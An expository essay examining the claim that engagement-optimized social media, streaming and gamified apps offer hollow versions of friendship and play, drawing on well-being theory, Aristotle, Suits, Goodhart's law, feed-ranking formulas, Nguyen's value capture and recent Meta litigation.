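# Engagement-Optimized Technology and Hollow Versions of Friendship and Play

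## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Engagement-optimized technology is software whose makers adjust it to raise engagement, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, comments, watch time and return visits. Examples include social networks, video feeds, live-streaming sites and many free phone games. Critics often point out that someone may have 5,000 followers on a social network and nobody to call when the car breaks down at midnight. The follower count, which engineers worked hard to increase, looks like evidence of a full social life, yet the person lacks most of what people want friends for. Critics also complain that some phone games use points, badges and daily streaks to keep people playing for months, though the players would struggle to say that they were having fun.

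The critics call such a result a hollow version, or counterfeit, meaning something that has the outward features of a good but lacks what makes it valuable. Their argument has five premises.

1. Friendship and play are goods. Each makes a life go better in itself, and not only because it leads to something else.
2. For each good there is a stand-in, a measurable quantity that people or firms use in place of the good itself. Follower counts and likes stand in for friendship; points, streaks and hours in the app stand in for play.
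3. An optimizer has pushed on the stand-in. An optimizer is any process that searches for whatever scores highest on a target, whether a firm running tests on its users, a ranking algorithm or an AI system.
4. The result is a hollow version of the good.
5. More capable optimizers, working on stand-ins of the same sort, will do the same more thoroughly.

Anyone can check premises 2 and 3 against how the products work. Premise 4 is harder to check, because judging whether the substance of friendship is missing requires some idea of what that substance is.

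### Well-being, and the trouble with a one-word entry

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of it into three families. Hedonists think well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think it is getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists think several things, typically including friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, adds that the theory names no underlying feature that all these goods share.

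Premise 1 fits best with the objective list. The usual argument for looking beyond pleasure is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user any experience she likes, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing that she is plugged in. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a big mistake. The machine provides an extreme hollow version of achievement, since the user has every inner sign of having written a novel without having written one. Hedonists can reply that people who care about things other than pleasure tend to end up with more pleasure, so hedonism itself can explain why the machine repels them.

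Desire theorists reach Nozick's verdict for a different reason: a person who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one. They too can call a product hollow if its users want friends and get followers, but not if the users want followers for their own sake. Many economists go further and infer what people want from what they choose, an assumption called revealed preference. On that assumption, someone who opens an app forty times a day shows that the app serves her. Derek Parfit's imaginary drug casts doubt on this inference. The drug gives no pleasure but produces a strong desire for another dose every morning, and the supply is free and endless. Someone on the drug would satisfy a great many desires, yet it is hard to see what reason anyone has to start taking it. Some desire theorists respond by giving priority to desires about one's life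 as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict.

The objective list theory also faces a persistent objection that it seems elitist, because it seems to let a philosopher tell a contented user that her life is missing something. Some theorists respond by adopting a hybrid theory, on which friendship benefits a person only if she also wants or enjoys it. They can still call a pleasant counterfeit hollow, because the user enjoys it without having a friendship. Others accept that the objective list theory is elitist but reply that it can still be true. Neither response implies that anyone should take the app away, since a person can hold a demanding theory of well-being and still firmly oppose interfering in other people's lives.

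None of this yet settles premise 4. A list that includes "friendship" offers no test for telling a friendship from something that resembles one, and an engineer who took the word as a specification could meet it with whatever the company's database already labels a friend. Philosophers guard against this by adding adjectives. Brad Hooker, writing on the elements of well-being, lists "significant achievement" and "knowledge of important matters", and Rice lists "loving relationships" and "meaningful knowledge". Hooker adds no adjective to friendship, though, and Rice adds none to achievement. Even where the adjectives appear, a database has no column for whether a relationship is loving or an achievement is significant, so somebody has to spell out what those words mean.

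### Friendship and game-playing

The classic account of friendship comes from Aristotle's *The Nicomachean Ethics*. He starts with wine, which people can love but not befriend, because it does not love them back and they wish it well only so that it will keep until they drink it. Friends wish each other good for the other's own sake, and each knows that the other does. Two people who admire each other from a distance, unaware that the feeling is mutual, are therefore not friends.

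A follower count records only one-sided clicks, so it is no evidence that any of these conditions holds. Aristotle also denied that someone is a friend if he cares for the other only for some use he will make of him. And he thought that a person could not have many good friends. He compared the number of friends to the population of a city, for which ten people are too few and a hundred thousand too many, and suggested that the upper limit may be the largest number with whom one can share a life, which is far fewer than five thousand.

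Aristotle's account of friendship also includes people who wish each other well because each finds the other enjoyable or helpful. Mutual, acknowledged goodwill does not obviously require meeting in person, so two people who play an online game together every evening may well qualify as friends, but a streamer and a viewer whose name she has never learned do not.

For play, the most useful account is narrower and concerns games. Wittgenstein had used "game" as his main example of a word without a definition. Bernard Suits disagreed, and in *The Grasshopper* (1978) he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Thomas Hurka, in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good*, explains the three parts of the full definition:

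- The player pursues a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game. In golf, it is that a ball should end up in a hole.
- The rules forbid the most efficient way of reaching the goal. A golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in.
- The player accepts the rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a machine is also using inefficient means, but he regrets it, and he is not playing.

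An activity can meet this definition and still be worth very little. Hurka says that rock, paper, scissors is a game but not a very good one, because it is not difficult. He thinks difficulty is what makes success in a game an achievement, and he offers a deliberately artificial way of measuring it. Each goal a person achieves counts for one unit of value, plus one more for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated achievements are then worth 7. Seven goals arranged in a pyramid, with four at the bottom serving two in the middle, which serve one at the top, are worth 17. The bottom four are worth 1 each, the middle two 3 each and the top one 7. Hurka adds that one might deny much value to achievements whose subordinate goals are all of the same repetitive type. By that standard, a game that consists of making the same tap ten thousand times would have little value.

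John Tasioulas replies in Hurka and Tasioulas that the primary good in games is play, not achievement. If he is right, being easy counts less against a game, and whether the player is really playing counts more. In *Homo Ludens*, a review of Suits's *The Grasshopper*, Kontos (1981) reports that Suits's characters describe play as doing things "we value for their own sake", and that Suits separates genuine game-playing from the "games" people go through under psychological compulsion, much as ants have to work. A casual game (easy to learn, usually on a phone, played in short sessions) might therefore be hollow because it is too easy or because people keep playing it compulsively after they stop wanting to, and each claim needs its own evidence.

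### When a measure becomes a target

The step from premise 3 to premise 4 relies on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. While advising the Bank of England, he noticed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it to control something. The common wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 discussion of examinations and is quoted in Parker, Parsons and Azevedo's *Goodhart’s Law*.

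A measure usually has several causes, and the good it is meant to track is only one of them. People comment on a post because they care about the writer, but also because they are annoyed, bored, or hoping to win a prize draw. While nobody is trying to raise the number of comments, these causes may stay in rough proportion, so a post with many comments is probably one that people cared about. Once somebody looks for whatever brings in the most comments, they tend to find the cause that is easiest to produce, which is rarely affection. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, gives a real example in an essay on recommendation algorithms for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2023). Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Sexualized and misleading thumbnails became ubiquitous, and the company switched to ranking by watch time.

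However, Goodhart's law is weaker than premise 4. If follower counts lose their link to friendship, a high count is no longer good evidence that a person has friends, but that doesn't mean the person has fewer or worse friends than before. That would follow only if the product took up time and attention that would have gone to friendship, or if people mistook followers for friends and stopped looking for friends. Experiments are needed to find out whether either happens.

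### How a feed ranks posts

On a social network, the optimizer is largely a recommender system, software that predicts how a user will respond to each item and orders what the user sees. Companies have larger aims, such as earning advertising revenue and keeping users content enough to return. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute explains that these aims do not drive the ranking directly because nobody has a good way to connect showing someone a particular post at a given moment with its effect months later. Engagement, by contrast, provides feedback on every post.

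The calculation is short. X, formerly Twitter, published an engagement formula in 2023, and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, judged the system to be of the standard kind that most major platforms use. The company released the code for a newer system in January 2026, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and the notes that X (2026) supplied with the May update give the same basic rule. The software predicts the probability that this user will take each of a number of actions on this post. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

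score = (weight × probability) for action 1 + (weight × probability) for action 2 + …

Welcome actions such as liking and reposting have positive weights. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones.

For example, either of two posts could go at the top of one person's feed. In one, a friend writes that her father is home from hospital. In the other, a stranger writes that adults who watch cartoons should lose the vote. The numbers in the table are invented.

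| Action | Weight | Probability, friend's post | Probability, stranger's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Report | −50 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| **Score** | | **0.65** | **0.75** |

The friend's post scores 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.65. The stranger's post scores 0.05 + 1.20 − 0.50 = 0.75 and ranks first, although the user is six times as likely to like the friend's post and ten times as likely to report the stranger's. The stranger's post ranks first only because the reply weight is above 8.75. At a weight of 5, the friend's post would rank first, 0.45 to 0.15.

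Real systems add many refinements. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of code that X released later in 2026, counts about sixty predictions for each post, followed by adjustments such as cutting an author's second post to 62.5% of its score. It also explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post, and not the total number of times people have done so. Many people wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because the weight on a report was 468 times the weight on a like. Reports are so rare that the prediction would hardly affect the ranking without a very large weight.

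No term in the sum measures whether the friend would be glad of a phone call. A reply may be a fair sign of interest in the friend's case and a poor one in the stranger's, but the formula treats both alike. Researchers have measured a gap of this kind on X. In a study that Stanford HAI describes in *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users about their values and compared posts from the accounts they followed with posts in the algorithm's feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's values than those in line with them. This is good evidence that engagement can differ from what people say they care about, though the study did not measure friendship.

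### Where the three views divide

People who think these products replace friendship and play with hollow versions accept all five premises. Some also claim that simplified, usually numerical versions of users' values take over their reasoning, a process the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture.

Defenders of the products reject premise 4, saying that users get real goods. This leaves premise 5 with no cases to generalize from. They can grant that firms pursue engagement and still point out that actual friends exchange likes, or that an easy game on the train is perfectly good play. Some also revise premise 1, replacing the objective list with what people enjoy or choose.

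People who blame a badly chosen target accept premises 1 to 3 and, for many products, premise 4, but they reject premise 5 as a general prediction. They think the harm came from particular decisions, such as the heavy weights Facebook once put on comments and reshares, and that the same optimization would benefit users if it were aimed at a better measure. Narayanan leans this way in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He argues that calls to return to chronological feeds confuse recommendation in general with engagement optimization, the only kind most users have encountered. Critics who accept premise 5 doubt that anyone can define a measure of friendship or play that would stay accurate once a system optimized for it.

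## The view that these products replace friendship and play with hollow versions

Goodhart's law can explain why a follower count stops being evidence of friendship, but not why somebody with 5,000 followers would stop looking for friends. People who think the products are hollow have two explanations for that. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) argues that numbers such as follower counts can change what a person wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, argued in a 2007 post on the discussion site LessWrong that people's wants could stay the same and they could still fall for a product that imitates what they want.

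### How a number takes over

Nguyen begins with a relative of his who went on a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley. She was looking forward to museums, operas and long dinners. John and Shelley wore Fitbits, which count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it involved too few. They cancelled dinners because they had not yet reached their daily step goal. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. He guesses that the step count was so much clearer than their other reasons that it drowned them out, since there was "no Artbit or Friendbit to compete".

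He says that value capture happens when three things are true:

1. A person has values that are rich and subtle, or is still working out what her values are.
2. She spends time in a setting, often an institution, that presents an explicit version of one of those values. This version is typically simpler than her own and often numerical.
3. The explicit version, exactly as she found it, comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life.

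In one of his examples, a person joins Twitter to connect with people and have fun, but comes to care more about likes, retweets and followers.

The third condition excludes many cases. Someone who aims for a daily step count, but asks after a few months whether she feels better and would drop the target if she didn't, is only using a rule of thumb. Someone whose friend talks her into liking jazz isn't captured either, if she goes on to develop her own tastes. But capture need not change what a person says she values. An academic may say throughout his career that he cares about truth, yet judge each of his articles by its citations. Nguyen calls this application capture. It is probably the more plausible form on social networks, since few people would say they value followers above friends, but quite a few may check their follower count to see how things are going.

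The best evidence in the paper concerns American law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder say that before *US News and World Report* started ranking the schools, applicants often had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because the schools had different missions. They studied online discussions among applicants and found that the rankings came to dominate most people's choices. Employers look at the rankings too, so an applicant could sensibly follow them without caring about them, but the sociologists thought that most applicants cared about the rank itself.

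The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a cleaner case because no concrete reward depended on a country's position. The committee behind it warned loudly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, but governments still became very keen to climb it. Both examples suggest that people and institutions can come to care about a number for its own sake. Neither is about friendship, so applying them to follower counts relies on analogy.

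### Why crisp numbers win

Part of Nguyen's explanation is about private reasoning. Psychologists have found that people more readily believe a claim that is easy to take in, even if it's easy only because of a more legible font. Numbers are very familiar, so they benefit from the same tendency. Numbers also relieve people of difficult comparisons. A person deciding between dinner with a friend, an early night and unfinished work has no unit for comparing them and no way to find out afterwards whether she chose well. If she has a number to raise, she knows what to do and how well she has done it.

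The rest is about justifying oneself to other people. Nguyen invites readers to try explaining why a sour cabbage casserole comforts them on a bleak day. *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about his work, recounts that he has since taken up the yo-yo and gets odd looks when he mentions it at dinner parties. If he were trying to beat a record, everyone at the table would understand at once. Friendship has the same disadvantage, because it is hard to convey what is good about a particular friend to anyone who has not met him, whereas having 5,000 followers needs no explanation.

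Nguyen does not think value capture is always wrong, or that it happens against people's will. People buy Fitbits because they want the motivation. He objects because he thinks people live better by values they have adjusted to fit themselves. He takes this from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks people try out a goal, notice whether it interests or bores them, and revise it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he was miserable trying to work his way up the standard scale of difficulty. He became happy once he started looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them delicately. Twitter's users have less room than climbers to make such adjustments, since they can't change how the company counts likes.

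This also gives Nguyen an answer to people who blame a badly chosen target. Large organizations need measures that mean the same thing everywhere, he argues, and a measure can do that only by leaving out whatever takes local knowledge to judge. His example is the hide, an old English unit defined as enough land to support an average family. A hide in a fertile valley was smaller than one in a desert, and only people who knew the place could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can work with it, but it doesn't show whether the land can feed a family. If Nguyen is right, even an improved measure of friendship that worked for a billion users would leave out what takes local knowledge to judge. He accepts that loss for some shared projects, such as vaccination and cutting carbon emissions, but he wants people to keep large-scale measures from taking over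 the more intimate parts of their lives.

### Likes and the aims of conversation

People talk to each other to inform, persuade, make friends and work out what is true. In *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* (2021), Nguyen argues that Twitter constantly tempts its users to pursue a higher score instead. Gamification means adding game elements such as points, badges and leaderboards to activities that are not games, and Twitter does this by attaching a public score to every remark.

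Nguyen doesn't think the score respects everyone's aims, even though it adds up likes that readers give for their own reasons. People usually click straight away or not at all, so remarks that please immediately score higher than remarks that readers come to appreciate weeks later. The total also doesn't measure how much a remark meant to anyone. He compares it to Rotten Tomatoes, which reports the percentage of critics who gave a film a positive review. A film that every critic finds slightly above average scores 100%, while one that half of them find brilliant and half find baffling scores 50%. Once everybody is after the same total, people who came to the site for different reasons end up trying to please the same crowd.

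The point about how much a remark meant is the one most relevant to friendship. Nguyen sometimes says things in class that he expects to reach only one or two students, and he is content if they do. A lot of what friends say to each other also matters to only one or two people, so a message that gets somebody through a terrible week might get only one like.

Nguyen objects to all this even though he loves games, in which players pursue goals as arbitrary as likes. He explains the difference by distinguishing achievement play, in which people play because they want to win, from striving play, in which they temporarily take on the desire to win because they enjoy the struggle. Nguyen and his spouse are striving players. They try as hard as they can to win each game, but they avoid getting too good at it between games. If they have found a game at which they are evenly matched and one of them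 comes across a strategy guide, that person won't read it, even though reading it would mean winning more often.

A striving player changes her aims for the sake of pleasure. She loses nothing by doing so, because the aim she adopts has no value in itself and she drops it when the game ends. Someone who loses at charades but has a lovely evening got what she came for. The other players also know it is a game, so when one basketball player blocks another's pass, nobody takes the block as a sign of dislike.

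Conversation differs in both respects. The aims that a Twitter user trades away, such as understanding someone or making a friend, were worth having, and her readers assume she means what she writes. If she treats the site as a game and posts whatever spreads furthest, she misleads them. If chasing likes becomes her lasting aim, this is value capture. Nguyen thinks a user can avoid both by treating followers roughly as a sensible person treats money. A campaigner who wants followers in order to spread her cause will not post something popular that would damage the cause.

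This explanation fits striving play better than achievement play. A chess player whose main aim is to raise her rating still wants that after the game ends, and it isn't obvious that she differs much from someone who wants more followers. Nguyen also stresses that Twitter tempts people to change their aims but doesn't force them to, which leaves open how many have.

### What *The Score* adds

Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) broadens these arguments and presents them to general readers. In Prospect's *C Thi Nguyen* (2026), he says he set out to explain the effects of algorithms and gamification over the past 20 years, and came to see them as the latest step in a 400-year effort to turn every part of life into data. He calls the difference between what is important and what bureaucracies can easily track "the gap". In a passage that Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026) quotes, he says social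 media lets almost anybody speak but makes everyone find things to read through a few search algorithms.

The book's main puzzle is why scores make games delightful but work and education dreary. Nguyen's answer, as 99% Invisible reports it, is that players control a game's scores, while employees don't control their targets. Someone who dislikes a game can stop playing without consequence, but someone who ignores her targets at work may lose her job. Social networks fall in between, because anyone can leave, but a person whose friends arrange everything in one app will miss some parties if she does.

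Nguyen also applies his argument to screen time, a measure that critics of technology like to use. He sometimes catches himself thinking that he should cut his nine-year-old's screen time. Then one week his own total rose sharply because he had been reading two translations of Kant on his iPad. His child might be playing mindless clicking games, watching videos about how the world wars began, or constructing Minecraft buildings with working logic gates, but the device records only minutes. This is a problem for anyone who cites the hours people spend on a product as evidence that it is hollow, and equally for a company that cites them as proof that people value it.

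The book's advice is modest. Nguyen suggests keeping some ironic distance, so that a person who needs subscribers in order to communicate remembers that communication is her goal. People who control a scoring system can redesign it, and he now has the students in one of his classes design their own grading. But Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes him as saying that it is "incredibly hard" to stop playing somebody else's game, and that he has no great answer.

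Reviewers mostly liked *The Score*. In the extracts on Book Marks' page *The Score*, one reviewer calls the book "brilliant and wildly original", while another thinks Nguyen hopes for too much from games as an outlet for serious conflicts. David Runciman, writing in the *London Review of Books*, finds the division between liberating games and oppressive metrics too binary (quoted in Boing Boing's *Games matter because games don't matter, says a philosopher*, 2026). That seems a fair criticism of the slogans, though Nguyen told *Prospect* that he thinks in terms of trade-offs.

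W. Eric Martin, who writes about board games, objects more specifically that a game's scoring is an integral part of the game, whereas a country's GDP or a film's takings are only numbers that people mistake for scores. This objection has less force against likes, because the company designed them into the product and displays them on every post. Martin also disputes Nguyen's claim that serious users of BoardGameGeek, a site that ranks board games, don't put much stock in its rankings, pointing out that publishers boast of their rank in advertisements. If he is right, even people who regularly invent and discard scoring systems can't be relied on to stay detached from a number.

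### The cue without the good

Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on any change in people's values. A superstimulus is an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved response more strongly than the thing the response evolved for. His example, which LessWrong quotes, is a candy bar, which contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything hunter-gatherers could find. People who eat candy bars want just what their ancestors wanted. Tastiness was a fairly reliable sign of nourishment in the foods those ancestors found, but manufacturers worked out what the tongue responds to and supplied that on its own.

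Yudkowsky applied this to video games, when several people had already died after playing online for days without rest. He guessed at some of what makes games addictive: challenges pitched between too easy and impossible, rewards at irregular intervals, a score that keeps rising, and other people to play with. He argued that competition would make things worse. A firm that makes its game 5% more addictive might take half of a rival's customers, so firms have a reason to keep making games more addictive well past the point where they start to harm players. Firms face no equally strong pressure to make games good for players, just as candy makers don't compete on nutrition, which customers can't taste.

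The same argument applies to friendship. In a small band whose members depended on each other, a sign of approval usually came from someone who might share food or help in a fight. Someone with a phone can receive several hundred signs of approval in a day from people who would do neither.

One reply is that people know their own weaknesses. Somebody who can't resist candy can avoid working next to a vending machine, and somebody who expects to get hooked on a game may never buy it, so the maker loses a sale. The reply works only if people judge their self-control accurately, and Yudkowsky adds that even successful resistance takes effort.

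A more serious difficulty is that a strong stimulus can be good for people. A great novel is probably more gripping than any story told around a prehistoric fire, and nobody calls it a counterfeit. The definition on LessWrong avoids this problem by counting only inventions that are "detrimental to survival, reproduction, or other high-level goals", but then someone has to show that a product is detrimental before calling it a superstimulus. Thinking Complete's *The age of superstimuli* (2018) is suitably cautious, presenting the idea as one of several ways to understand behaviour, each misleading in some respects. A chemist can measure what is missing from candy, but identifying what is missing from a product's version of friendship or play requires an account of what friendship and play consist of.

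### Followers, streamers, badges and casual games

Aristotle's conditions for friendship, Suits's definition of a game and Hurka's point about difficulty allow a more exact charge against each product.

| Case | What it can provide | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | Goodwill from some of the people who follow | Goodwill in both directions, with each person aware of it |
| Streamers | A viewer's sincere goodwill towards the streamer | Goodwill from the streamer towards that particular viewer |
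| Badges | A clear goal | A rule against the easiest way of reaching the goal |
| Casual games | Everything in Suits's definition | Difficulty, in some games; free choice, for some players |

Following somebody can express affection, curiosity or dislike, and the count is the same in each case.

Streamers broadcast live video of themselves, often playing games, while viewers type comments. Viewers can form what researchers call a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond with a performer who doesn't know them. A viewer may know the streamer's moods and history and wish her well without expecting anything in return. When she reads his comment aloud, she does recognize him for a moment, but she can't know or care about ten thousand people individually. A streamer who remembers the names and troubles of a dozen regulars might well be friends with them, so the problem comes more from the size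 of the audience than from the fact that they meet through a screen.

Badges fail in a different way. Martin describes a period when he raced through the easiest lessons on Duolingo, a language-learning app, just before midnight to keep his streak of consecutive days. His streak kept growing, though he learned little. The rules of golf forbid carrying the ball to the hole, but nothing stopped Martin from choosing the easiest lesson. For a related reason, Nguyen thinks gamified activities are not really games. A basket in basketball counts as one partly because the player dribbled on the way, and nothing comparable is true of a like or a step. Ian Bogost, who designed the parody game Cow Clicker, called gamification "bullshit". But Nguyen allows that learning a language may have a naturally simple target, in which case points might motivate people without distorting much.

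Casual games are the hardest case for the critics because most of them are clearly games. In a puzzle about swapping coloured sweets to line up three of a kind, the player accepts limits on which sweets she can move because those limits make the puzzle possible. Critics can still object that such games are easy or compulsive, but some levels are very hard, and many players put the phone away when their train arrives. Nguyen's story about the strategy guide suggests a test for individual players. Someone who would happily pay to have a level completed for her is not playing for the struggle, and if she doesn't care about winning either, it is hard to say what she is playing for.

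### Two diagnoses, two remedies

Value capture fits followers and badges best, since both involve a number that a person can adopt as an aim. It fits streams badly, because a viewer has no score to raise. Streams attract viewers with a familiar face and a friendly voice, as the superstimulus argument would predict. Casual games have scores, but few people care about them the next morning, so the bright, frequent signs of progress probably explain more of the games' appeal. A like can fit both explanations, since it can serve as a sign of approval and as a point.

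The best remedy depends on this difference. If a woman has come to judge her social life by her follower count, a daily time limit will do little for her, because she can spend the permitted hour chasing followers. Hiding the count might help, as might anything that gets her to ask whether chasing it is good for her. If she instead wants friends but keeps watching streams because they feel like company, hiding the count would not make the streams less appealing. A time limit or removing the app from her phone would help her more, because she already wants the evenings this would free. A designer could also tie the app's cues to actual friendship, for instance by sending notifications only when a friend proposes meeting.

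The two explanations also predict different responses from users. Someone drawn in by a superstimulus should often regret the hours and welcome help in cutting them down, while someone whose values have changed should object to the help. Surveys of regret are therefore a reasonable test of the superstimulus argument. Value capture is harder to refute because it is compatible with contented users, and Nguyen says that people in this condition can be wholehearted and energetic. His claim can still be tested, because he argues that values people have tailored to themselves support a richer and more interested life. If so, people who adopt outside metrics as their values should on the whole be more bored and listless than people who don't. If they aren't, he would have to fall back on the idea that shaping one's own values is good in itself, an argument he considers and is undecided about.

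Theories of well-being also treat the two cases differently. A desire theorist can easily call the streams hollow because the viewer still wants friends, but value capture can remove that desire, which the complaint relies on. Critics who think a contented, captured user is worse off therefore rely much more on an objective-list theory.

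## The view that users get real goods

Defenders of engagement-optimized products need to show only that users commonly get something worth having, not that every hour on them is worthwhile. Some appeal to what people choose, and others to what friendship requires. A few argue that simplified goals can be good for people, or that an experience that feels as good as friendship leaves nothing out.

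### What people choose

Billions of people choose to open these products every day, and the obvious explanation is that they find them useful. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made this argument in February 2026 while testifying in a young woman's lawsuit over social media addiction. He said he believed that "if something is valuable, people will use it more because it's useful to them" (Education Week, 2026). A critic who disagrees has to claim that a large part of humanity is wrong about how to spend its own time.

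A federal judge has drawn a similar inference about posts from friends. In November 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission lost its case accusing Meta of monopolizing personal social networking. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that the distinction between social networking and other social media had broken down. According to PPC Land, Judge James Boasberg found that people spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. Pixel Envy's *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case* quotes his conclusion that, whatever users might say, Meta was "giving its customers what they want", namely videos from strangers.

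The judge cited Meta's own experiments, but nearly all of that paragraph is redacted in the public version of the ruling. Pixel Envy points out that readers can't tell whether the experimenters asked people anything or only counted minutes, and suspects the latter. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable, but jurors also saw internal milestones that projected a rise in daily Instagram use from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026, the Daily Journal reports. He denied that such milestones were meant to maximize scrolling and said that Meta had moved away from its earlier time goals. Still, if a company looks for changes that raise the minutes, Goodhart's law applies again. Minutes are then weak evidence that users benefit, because they can rise when the product gets better or when it gets harder to put down.

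Users' own descriptions of the products don't always support this view. When Zuckerberg testified for a separate case in New Mexico, a lawyer asked him whether users had repeatedly told him over 15 years that they found the products addictive. He replied that people sometimes use the word "colloquially", according to Fortune (2026). That is a fair point, since someone who calls a biscuit addictive isn't reporting a disorder. But anyone who defends the products by pointing to users' choices needs a reason to discount what those users say. Economists have looked for better evidence by asking what people would pay to keep or lose social media, and by modelling users whose preferences conflict.

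Defenders also say that it is paternalistic to call other people's pleasures hollow. Zuckerberg called proposals to remove beauty filters for photos paternalistic, though experts hired by Meta said the filters contributed to body-image problems among young girls. The company kept the filters available but decided not to recommend them, as he explains in Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). That was a reasonable compromise, but it implies that Meta thought the filters may be bad for some of the people who would choose them. Respect for choice is a good reason to leave filters and videos available to adults, but a much weaker reason to put them at the top of somebody's feed.

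The antitrust ruling also complicates the claim that users get friendship. If people go to Instagram mainly for strangers' videos, they mostly get entertainment. That entertainment may be perfectly good, and no more a counterfeit of friendship than television is. But a defender who relies on the 7% figure weakens her own case that the product brings friends together.

### Whether friends can share a life online

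Friends also use private messages, group chats and online games, and several philosophers think that a friendship carried on entirely through these can meet Aristotle's conditions. Elder (2014), in *Excellent online friendships*, starts from Aristotle's claim that the best friendships rest on a shared life, which for human beings means sharing conversation and thought, not just feeding in the same place as cattle do. Elder argues that friends can reason together, play and exchange ideas through social media, so they can share the parts of life that matter. Letters offer a precedent, since Voltaire and Catherine the Great wrote to each other for about fifteen years without ever meeting.

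Cocking and Matthews (2000) make the best-known case against this view in *Unreal Friends?*. They think people become close partly by noticing things about each other that neither meant to reveal. A man thinks the three deadlocks on his front door are merely prudent. His friend watches him fuss over them, sees that he is frightened, and teases him or tries to reassure him. A woman goes quiet when her former partner walks into a party, so her friend makes a joke or gets her out of the room. In both cases the friend shows affection by responding to something the other person revealed unintentionally, and that response may change how the other person sees themselves.

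Someone who writes emails can leave all this out. He chooses when to reply, drafts his answer, and never mentions the locks because he sees nothing to mention. Cocking and Matthews argue that even if two people are sincere and want to be friends, a close friendship formed purely by text is "simply psychologically impossible".

They consider an objection about two "diligent disclosers", who know about this problem and painstakingly report their own failings, moods and reactions. They reply that a person can't report what he hasn't noticed about himself, and that reporting the rest would spoil it. When a friend makes a sarcastic remark, gets an eye-roll and blushes, the exchange takes about two seconds and is funny. A written account of it would be tedious, and the reader might doubt its sincerity.

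In *Real friends*, Briggle (2008) argues the opposite, that people who meet in person are often constrained and insincere, and that distance gives them the courage to be candid. He also thinks that most spoken conversation is too hasty to create deep bonds, whereas writing makes people more attentive to their own character and to their friend's. Both sides are probably right about some people, since some reveal more than they intend in person and others can say what they mean only in writing.

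Kaliarnta (2016), in *Using Aristotle's theory of friendship to classify online friendships*, answers a later group of critics, who worry that people online show only their best side. She imagines a teenager who claims on Facebook to love Jane Austen. Her classmates, who know she has never read the novels, publicly ask when she started. Kaliarnta also quotes Elder's observation that online conversations leave "paper trails", so anyone can compare what a person says in private with what he posts on his wall. Both replies are good, but the first relies on friends who already know each other offline, and the second shows only that one can find out a lot about a person, which is possible without being their friend.

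Some friendships may also work better online. *On Friendship Between Online Equals* (2014) argues that people who are too unequal offline to be friends in Aristotle's sense can sometimes meet as equals online. Cocking and Matthews grant that text is a gentler way into social life for people who are very shy or have difficulty speaking, and that a world with such contact may be better than one without it.

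The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Cocking and Matthews discuss only friendships that begin and continue in text. They leave open the question of video calls and don't consider how the internet affects existing friendships, which are the ones most people use it for. Defenders mostly defend conversation. Their arguments give good reason to reject the idea that a friendship is hollow because it runs through a screen, but very little reason to value follower counts.

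These arguments also show only that good online friendships are possible. Critics of engagement-optimized products can accept this and still argue that a feed ranked by engagement makes such friendships rarer. A pub also makes money from friends, but its landlord doesn't decide which of them can be heard, whereas a ranked feed affects which friends' posts a user sees. Elder recommends using the idea of a shared life to judge particular features of social media. By that standard, a group chat might do well while a public like count on the same app does badly.

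### When a simplified goal helps

Nguyen fears that simple, numerical goals will displace people's richer values, but some enthusiasts think such goals are just what people need. The best-known is Jane McGonigal, whose *Reality Is Broken* (2011) presents gamification as a way to use the motivating power of games to tackle problems as large as hunger and alienating work. Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, calls her promises large and prefers more modest examples, such as getting fitter or sharing the housework fairly. A couple may sincerely agree that both should wash up, yet one of them always does it. Since they already care about fairness, points would only need to help them act on it.

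Ridge's main argument is more surprising, because he defends value capture even when the simple value is false. He thinks a value can be wrong because it is inaccurate or because holding it makes a person's life go worse. The two usually go together, as when someone gives up the gym to get more steps. But he argues that one kind of wrongness can occur without the other in cases of addiction, and more generally whenever a series of sensible-looking decisions leads to a terrible outcome.

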